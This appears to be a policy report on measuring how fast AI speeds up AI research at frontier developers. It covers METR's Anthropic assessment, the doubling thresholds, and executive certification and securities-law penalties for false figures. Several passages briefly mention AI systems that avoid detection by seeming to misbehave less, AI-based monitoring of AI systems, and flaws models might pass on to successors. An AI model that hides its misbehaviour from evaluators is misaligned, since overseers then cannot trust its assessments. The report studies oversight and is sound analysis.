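METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside test therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures.

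METR has also begun to measure autonomy in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six models spend up to $10,000 each per run and found horizons between zero and $3,300. The apparent progress of two older models turned out to be random noise. The $2,500 figure is very uncertain, because METR estimated it from interviews with two contributors and the judgement of an AI model.

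In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

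### Research without an answer key

A benchmark that a computer can score leaves out much of what researchers do, including deciding which question to pursue and when to give up on an idea. Some groups have instead submitted AI-written papers to scientific conferences. But reviewers are inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a third method, called a shadow evaluation. They took the central research question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent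 months on the same problems.

One question was how to control the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when the data a model sees has changed from the data it learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips and full web access.

The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including fixing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The original researchers were also impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

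The agents failed at the next stage. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers within the setup kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of starting over. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

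Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model worked with realistic data, which was an improvement, and used up its whole budget in just over two days. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are too few for a precise estimate. If agents could produce an acceptable paper half of the time, both papers would still have a 25% chance of being rejected. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team released the reviews and agent logs so that others can check its interpretation, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that is not yet public.

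The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If developers mostly improve their models by raising well-defined scores, agents that fail at open questions could still speed up progress considerably. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of research over to AI entirely, which is consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues found about engineering.

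An evaluator inside a developer could run a larger version by picking 20 projects that the company finished after the model's training data ended, blocking the agents' access to the teams' code and messages, and having the teams grade the results. At $3,000 per project, model use would cost $60,000. If the teams rejected all 20 results, she could say with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate on such projects was below 14%.

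### What tests of released models miss

Outside tests usually come too late to describe the models that a developer's own staff use. The length of task that models can complete has doubled about every four months, so an internal model four months ahead of the public one could complete tasks twice as long as outsiders measure. In Mowshowitz's view, the results for unreleased models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue this.

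Developers may also deliberately limit the public version of a model. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts what Fable 5 can do on advanced AI research, the ability they wanted to measure. A low score on such a model would reflect the restriction more than what staff can do with an unrestricted version.

Staff also use models with the company's own code, tools and data, which public benchmarks don't reproduce. Giving outside testers access before release solves only part of this problem. METR (2026) had ten business days and five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5, including a version of the NanoGPT contest and a test of conceptual reasoning. It tried to judge from this and other evidence whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was not verifying compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

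After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also warned that a model that appears to misbehave less may have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's systems.

Some uses of AI never appear in a model's public documentation. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document published with Sol doesn't mention it.

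To measure the gap, an evaluator with inside access should get a list of every model that staff can use, including those still in training. She should then run the same tests on the newest internal model and the newest public one, testing each model once with public tools and once with the company's own. If the internal model completes 60% of the tasks with the company's tools and the public model completes 35% with public tools, readers can judge how far tests of the public model understate what the company's AI can do.

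## Estimating how much faster a whole company is moving

Anthropic's doubling threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, which no test of a single model can measure, even one run inside the company. To judge whether Anthropic has reached it, an evaluator must estimate how fast the company's models improve now, how fast they improved before, and how much of the difference AI caused. METR attempted this in its 2026 work at Anthropic.

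### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sets its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the current wording. Anthropic can reach the threshold through a single model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also reach it through its overall pace, if it will "observe or expect" its models to make two years of baseline progress in one year. For the pace test, three further points matter:

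- Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

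Anthropic says that doubling the pace "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Chan and colleagues described an earlier version of the threshold that used the pace of 2018–2024 as its baseline, so an evaluator has to check which version a company statement refers to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research, indicated either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

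OpenAI's Critical level includes a fivefold acceleration, while its High level is about uplift. A company could meet the High level without reaching Anthropic's doubling. For example, Kwa put uplift at Anthropic at about 2.5x. Under his rough rule to allow for compute, that speeds up research by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7x, which is less than double.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints part of METR's text in German. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon stop it.

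METR's researchers had reasons to expect a small speedup. Each further gain in AI tends to take more research than the last, and much of the progress depends on compute, so they thought a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

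Besides the scores, surveys and interviews, Mowshowitz lists several kinds of data Anthropic showed METR that bear directly on pace. They include the history of algorithmic efficiency (how much compute a given result takes), with separate figures for reinforcement learning and for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. METR also saw gains in the use of chips and data, records that credit progress to particular staff, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for but withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions.

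### How METR arrived at 1.9x

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's capabilities index, AECI. An index of this kind estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, so that models that took different tests fit on one scale. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Plot the index score of each Anthropic model against its date, including the models that the company never released.
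2. Fit one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to the later ones.
3. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

The later line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's comments on the forum LessWrong (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

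With an earlier slope of 15 points a year, METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x implies a current slope of 23 to 42 points a year. The interval is probably so wide because the later line covers only one year and a few models. METR's overall judgement is even less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The unreleased models strongly affect the slope of the line because they come last, and the points at the end of a line influence its slope most. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. He infers that these are versions of the same underlying model at different stages of training. If he is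 right, METR had fewer independent observations than its graph has points, and the interval is somewhat too narrow.

An evaluator should also check that the graph dates every model by the same event. Suppose it dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, two months before they would be released. A 29-point rise that seems to take 12 months would take 14 if all the models were dated by release. The slope would fall to 25 points a year and the acceleration to about 1.6x.

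### Other ways to draw the lines

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving itself).

The most criticized choice is how to treat Claude Mythos Preview. Philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for a jump, he finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Dprkay fits a jump plus a steeper line and gets a slope 1.63 times the old one.

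Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, a model released soon after Mythos Preview, placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. If all of that was a one-off jump, the year's rise without it is about 23 points instead of 29, and dividing 23 by 15 gives about 1.5x.

The same documentation placed Opus 4.7 only about one point above the earlier trend. Six months after October 2025, METR's steeper line would already be about seven points above the old one. In spring 2026, Mythos fitted the steeper line reasonably well and Opus 4.7 did not, so the case for a lasting change depended heavily on one large model. The models Anthropic trained between July and October made that case much stronger. Dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump without a change in slope.

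Subtracting a recent jump in compute would also understate the acceleration if earlier jumps stayed in the baseline. Developers have always increased compute in steps, so a line through the older models averages over those jumps. Comparing only the largest model of each generation would be fairer, but it would leave very few data points.

The estimates so far look like this:

| Source | Basis | Acceleration |
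|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 documentation, September 2026 | Company's own estimate | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 documentation | Company's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR | Index including unreleased models | 1.9x (interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR | Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2x (1.3x to 3x would not surprise it) |
| Ord | Index with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4x |
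| dprkay | Index with a jump and a new slope | 1.63x |

All of these estimates put progress well above the old pace, but only METR's come close to double it. An evaluator could therefore be confident that Anthropic has sped up, but much less confident about whether it has passed 2x.

The line visibly bends at October 2025, so that is a convenient place to put the break, but a break chosen after looking at the data tends to exaggerate the change. To address this, an evaluator can calculate the ratio for every possible break between, say, June 2025 and March 2026 and publish all the ratios. At the next developer, she should settle on the method before she sees the scores.

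### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. Rodriguez reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Either would make its earlier pace unusually slow. If the right baseline for Anthropic were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45x.

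Nostalgebraist makes a detailed version of this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, again by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

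An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not estimate a precise growth rate.

METR concedes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a weak reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and a new training method can make the trend steeper for years without any help from coding agents. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its gains from reinforcement learning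 and from pretraining changed separately. METR saw such data, but the public has not.

Industry-wide totals can similarly mislead, because growth in the total can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a steady 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, a regulator who watched only the best score from any company could mistake a change of leader for faster research.

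### Ruling out compute

Anthropic uses far more compute than it did two years ago, but this can explain a steeper line only if its compute began to grow faster. If a developer gains 15 index points a year by quadrupling its training compute every year, the line stays straight as long as compute keeps quadrupling.

METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for many kinds of training and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Someone evaluating another company could plot each model's training compute against its date and check whether growth sped up in the month the acceleration began. They would want the underlying job records, because a company could label part of a training run as an experiment.

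Compute for experiments needs a separate check, because METR's confident statement covers only training. Under the rule Kwa used, a company that doubled its experiment compute and kept the same staff would do research about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45) with no help from AI. Adding staff can also speed up research. Anthropic's threshold excludes gains from extra staff and compute, so an evaluator has to estimate what each contributed before crediting the rest to AI.

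### Where the 80% comes from

METR's published conclusion is that "a majority" of the current acceleration is probably due to AI. Rodriguez puts METR's best guess at about 80%. METR could publish only some of its reasons.

Staff reported large gains, and one researcher described promising directions the company had found because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude". The timing also fits, since the line bends in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Claude does not yet do major research alone, but researchers reported early signs of this in several parts of the training process.

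The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because many things changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and one coincidence can't show which of them caused the speedup. An evaluator with inside access could compare teams that adopted agents at different times. If the team that cleans training data adopted them in autumn 2025 and the team that designs chip software adopted them in spring 2026, the first team's efficiency gains should have sped up about half a year earlier. If both sped up in the same month, a common cause such as a new training method or extra compute would be more likely. METR saw surveys by team and efficiency records for several areas, so Anthropic probably has most of the data for this test.

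METR's 80% is still a judgement, and readers can do little more than decide how much to trust it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the part Anthropic let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

### Does 80% of 1.9x meet a threshold of 2x?

Let A be the total acceleration and s the share of the extra speed that AI caused. METR's wording assigns AI a share of the acceleration, which is the extra 0.9, and not of the whole pace. The acceleration due to AI is then

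1 + s(A − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

On this calculation, AI alone has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is below 2x. But Anthropic's policy uses a slightly different measure, and the policy's two baselines can give two more answers.

If the baseline is the fastest extended progress without AI, the relevant figure is the full 1.9x, provided AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. An 80% share easily meets that condition. Anthropic would then be just short of the 2x threshold, which is well inside METR's interval.

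The other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI. If other causes supplied 20% of the extra speed, the company would have reached 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times its old pace without AI. The speedup over this baseline is then 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6x.

| Reading | Result at 1.9x | Total acceleration needed to reach 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace against the old pace | 1.9x | 2.0x |
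| Old pace plus AI's share of the increase | 1.7x | 2.25x |
| Present pace against the present pace without AI | 1.6x | 2.7x |

Anthropic would pass under every reading of the policy if its total acceleration were 3x, the top of METR's range, and fail under every reading if it were 1.3x. Between about 2x and 2.7x, the answer depends on the reading, so an evaluator should get the company to commit to one in writing before producing an estimate.

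The third reading could also give a higher figure than 1.6x. It assumes that Anthropic would at least have kept up its old pace without AI, but METR expected diminishing returns to slow progress unless other inputs grew. If the pace without AI would have dropped to 0.9 of its old level, AI would be responsible for more than all of the acceleration, and the ratio would be 1.9 / 0.9, or about 2.1x. Nobody can directly observe the pace without AI, although experiments that withhold a new model from some teams would help to estimate it.

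Whether the trend should lead to even greater acceleration depends on bottlenecks. METR found no significant evidence that a lack of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but is not confident in that assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Benchmarks and real research

AECI consists of gradable tasks. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger version of this argument, using records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% reliability grew from June to October much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results would predict, and that the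 gap is widening.

Naam's data barely cover Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. They also measure how well AI handles real tasks at another company, while METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models improve. Both findings could hold if developers improve their models mainly through well-defined engineering and less through messy research. The findings would conflict if Anthropic's systems showed the same slow growth on real work. An evaluator could find out by sampling completed research tasks from each quarter and recording what share the agents finished without help, for each range of task lengths.

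Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades. METR says its estimate may also be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently and because more automation may bring more acceleration.

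METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and NDTV notes that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. In one outside check, economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. However, public data can test only whether the line bends, not what caused the bend.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

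In April 2026, Anthropic put itself "well short" of doubling its pace, but its August risk report no longer did so. According to Benzinga (2026), the report found that research was significantly faster with AI than without it, though not yet twice as fast, and Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements. Zinner quotes the report's estimate of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping it going.

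METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version implied 1.97x. It concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date of the models the report covered, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In October, with newer models and a steeper line, opinion at METR was less cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' project, wrote that, based on their report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold.

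Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, in the prospectus for people considering buying its shares. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

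The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it observes.

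A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores measure research done months earlier, so a company that waits for them will find out late that its pace has changed. If models take six months from the first experiments to a finished score, and the pace doubles in January, the scores begin to rise faster only in July.

But an outsider can't check a determination based on expectation the way METR checked past scores. The filing gives no dates, no names for the future models and no figure for the acceleration Anthropic expects. The forecasts METR saw are redacted. An evaluator could make such claims testable by having the company deposit its forecasts with her, including the score and completion date it expects for each of its next three models. If Anthropic forecast 15 points of progress in six months and its models gained 8, she could report that its expectations had been too high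 without publishing the forecasts.

Anthropic's plans for once it crosses the threshold include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to monitor it for threats from staff and from AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

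McCandlish had already written on 5 November, in a statement defending the redactions and reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the company would share its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A second estimate of 1.9x or 2.1x would be of little use to an evaluator unless the analysis also gave the baseline slope, the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI, and the reading of the threshold that it used.

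### A measure based on pretraining

OpenAI has offered another way to track a developer's pace, using the perplexity of its pretrained models. In November 2026 it published how this figure had improved over time, called on others to do the same and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

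Perplexity has no pass mark, so it can still show progress when models have nearly mastered other benchmarks. An evaluator can also check it with few resources, by running the developer's models on text that she collected herself and that nobody published before training ended. She would convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character, because developers divide text into pieces differently. She would also need each model's training compute, since a larger run lowers perplexity even if researchers discover nothing new.

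But pretraining is only one stage. A developer whose gains come mostly from reinforcement learning could double its pace with little change in perplexity. If nostalgebraist is right about what sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, much of both speedups might not have shown up in perplexity.

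## Signed statements, penalties and protection for insiders

No outsider could fully test the expectations behind Anthropic's statement of 10 November that it had met its doubling threshold. A regulator can still hold someone responsible for such a figure by requiring an attestation. A named executive signs a statement that the figure is true and that the process behind it works, and faces a penalty if the statement is false. This gives someone who can see all the records a personal reason to look at them, though the signature itself adds no evidence.

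### What executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed US company to sign two such certificates.

Under section 302, each of them certifies in every annual and quarterly report that:

- she has reviewed the report;
- to her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading;
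- to her knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's position in all material respects;
- she and her co-signer are responsible for the company's controls and have recently evaluated them;
- they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

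The SEC enforces section 302 in civil cases, which can lead to fines and bans from running a listed company. Section 906 is a criminal law with a shorter certificate, which says that the report follows the SEC's reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive commits a crime under section 906 only if she signs the certificate knowing that it is false. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if she also acts "willfully".

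It is hard to prove that an executive knew a signed statement was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the Act, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

Research on the certificates has found mixed results. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to certify their accounts, shortly before the Act made this routine. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that bank shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% when the banks' executives signed. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues studied large companies in general and found that investors reacted little to which ones had certified. The difference may be because banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders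 to read. If so, a signature could matter more on a figure as opaque as an automation index.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that managers manipulated accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, but more often changed real business decisions to improve their results, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Because so much else changed in 2002, including the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the study can't isolate the effect of requiring executives to sign. AI developers could respond in a similar way. An executive who has to certify the share of work that AI "leads" could tell researchers to give agents slightly closer direction, which would lower the figure without anyone lying.

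### Which laws punish a false figure

Several laws already punish false statements that a developer might make about AI doing its research:

| Law | False statements it punishes | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | About catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | $1 million per violation |
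| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | In the safety documents and reports that the Act requires | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a Commission request | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Securities Act, section 11 | In the documents for a share sale | None needed for the company | Investors' losses, up to the offer price |
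| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Any that mislead investors | Intent, or in most courts recklessness | Investors' losses, plus SEC fines |

The three AI laws would cover few automation figures. Anthropic published its 26% as a measure of research work, so it is not a statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework. If the figure were false, California's attorney general would probably have no case under SB 53. He would have a stronger case if the company used a false figure to argue that it was below its doubling threshold.

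Even with penalties for false statements, a vague statement can protect the developer. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration from AI, but the report's phrase "less than a factor of 2" would still be literally true if METR's figure of 1.97x were correct. Nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead.

The penalty for a false statement also depends on who receives it. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, but the law that sets this penalty doesn't cover lies to a nonprofit such as METR working under a private agreement. A developer that gives an evaluator altered records has probably broken a contract, and may have committed fraud if someone lost money as a result, but both are harder to pursue in court.

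### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law became much more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

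Anthropic's prospectus describes automating AI research as both a plan and a danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, a figure for how far Anthropic has automated its research would probably be material to investors.

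Reuters' *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a warning that using AI in research "may cause the capabilities of our models to advance more rapidly" than Anthropic's safety work. Models could also pass flaws on to their successors in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks take up 93 pages of the company's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX.

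The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so filing with the regulator does not mean that anyone checked these statements. The law relies on liability instead. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone intended it. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

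US law usually shields companies from lawsuits over forecasts that carry proper warnings, but the statutory shield doesn't apply to a first sale of shares. Anthropic's claim about acceleration, that it expects to double its pace, therefore has less protection than it would in a later annual report. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it, such as an internal forecast that points the other way.

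Courts also dislike warnings that present a danger as only possible when it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning of possible privacy failures without mentioning one it had already found. This gives companies good reason to make changes like Anthropic's on 2 November, when it added that a significant acceleration had previously gone unidentified.

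Under section 11, buyers can recover only the amount by which the shares have fallen below the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. They have nothing to claim while Anthropic trades above its $83 offer price. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives will have to certify that future annual and quarterly reports contain no material untruth. That certification would cover an automation figure in one of those reports, but no one has to certify the same figure in a blog post.

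### A certificate for an automation figure

A regulator could adapt section 302 to a claim like the invented one about 2,000 tasks drawn at random. A draft might read:

> I am the executive responsible for research at [developer], and I certify the following. I have read the attached claim that AI led 26% of the tasks that our data, training and infrastructure teams closed in August 2026, along with the definition of "led" and the rating instructions. We drew the sample from a complete list of those tasks, and nobody removed or re-rated a task after seeing the result. The same model rated the February and August tasks under the same instructions. I am responsible for the controls over this figure. My staff tested them in the past 90 days, and the annex lists every failure they found. I have given the evaluator every other estimate of this share that we made for August, and every staff complaint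 about how we produced it. I know of no fact that would make the figure misleading to someone judging whether we have crossed our safety threshold.

Points 5 and 6 are meant to prevent understatement, since a developer with several internal estimates can publish the lowest. The chief executive should sign as well, because otherwise she could say the head of research deceived her. Many listed companies have managers sign similar statements for their own departments. For an automation index, the engineer who runs the rating model would sign for point 3.

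Suppose an executive signs the statement "Claude leads 26% of our AI R&D work", and a prosecutor hires two researchers who re-rate the tasks and put the share at 21%. The executive replies that her staff read "leads" more generously. The prosecutor then weights the tasks by length and gets 8%, and she answers that she never promised to weight them. Since every figure fits some reasonable reading of the statement, he can't show that it was false, let alone that she knew it was.

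Point 2 of the certificate leaves much less room for judgement. If the logs show that somebody deleted 150 tasks on 3 September, and a message shows that the executive approved it, the statement was false and she knew it. A regulator should therefore have executives certify facts about procedure, and leave evaluators to test judgements by re-rating a sample. The SEC's first cases over false AI claims, in March 2024, concerned facts of this kind. The investment adviser Delphia had said it used its clients' data in its AI models when it hadn't, and it paid $225,000 to settle.

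Certificates could also lead developers to publish less if executives risk prison for false figures but face no penalty for withholding figures. Anthropic released its automation index voluntarily, but under such a rule its lawyers might have advised against it. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every large developer to publish a few figures and punishing false ones only if the signer knew they were false or ignored obvious warnings.

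### What a false figure would cost

A developer that treats lying purely as a business decision compares the gain from the lie, G, with the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the probability of getting caught and F is the size of the penalty. Lying isn't worthwhile if p × F is larger than G.

With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000. The gain from a false figure could be hundreds of times larger. If an inflated automation figure had raised the price of Anthropic's offering by 0.1%, the company would have received an extra $81 million. An understated figure could be worth a similar amount if it helped a developer avoid a pause. A developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI, the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, spends about $64 million a week, so avoiding a one-week pause could be worth more than 600 times the expected penalty.

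A penalty would have to exceed $810 million to deter an $81 million gain with a 10% chance of detection. A $1 million penalty would not be enough even if detection were certain. Ordinary damages that only returned the $81 million to investors would also be too small, because a developer with a 90% chance of keeping the money would still come out ahead on average.

Only the EU's fines are on the right scale. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The maximum EU fine would be about $2 billion, so the expected cost would be $200 million at a 10% chance of detection. But the Commission can impose that fine for a false figure only if the developer gave it in response to a formal request, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

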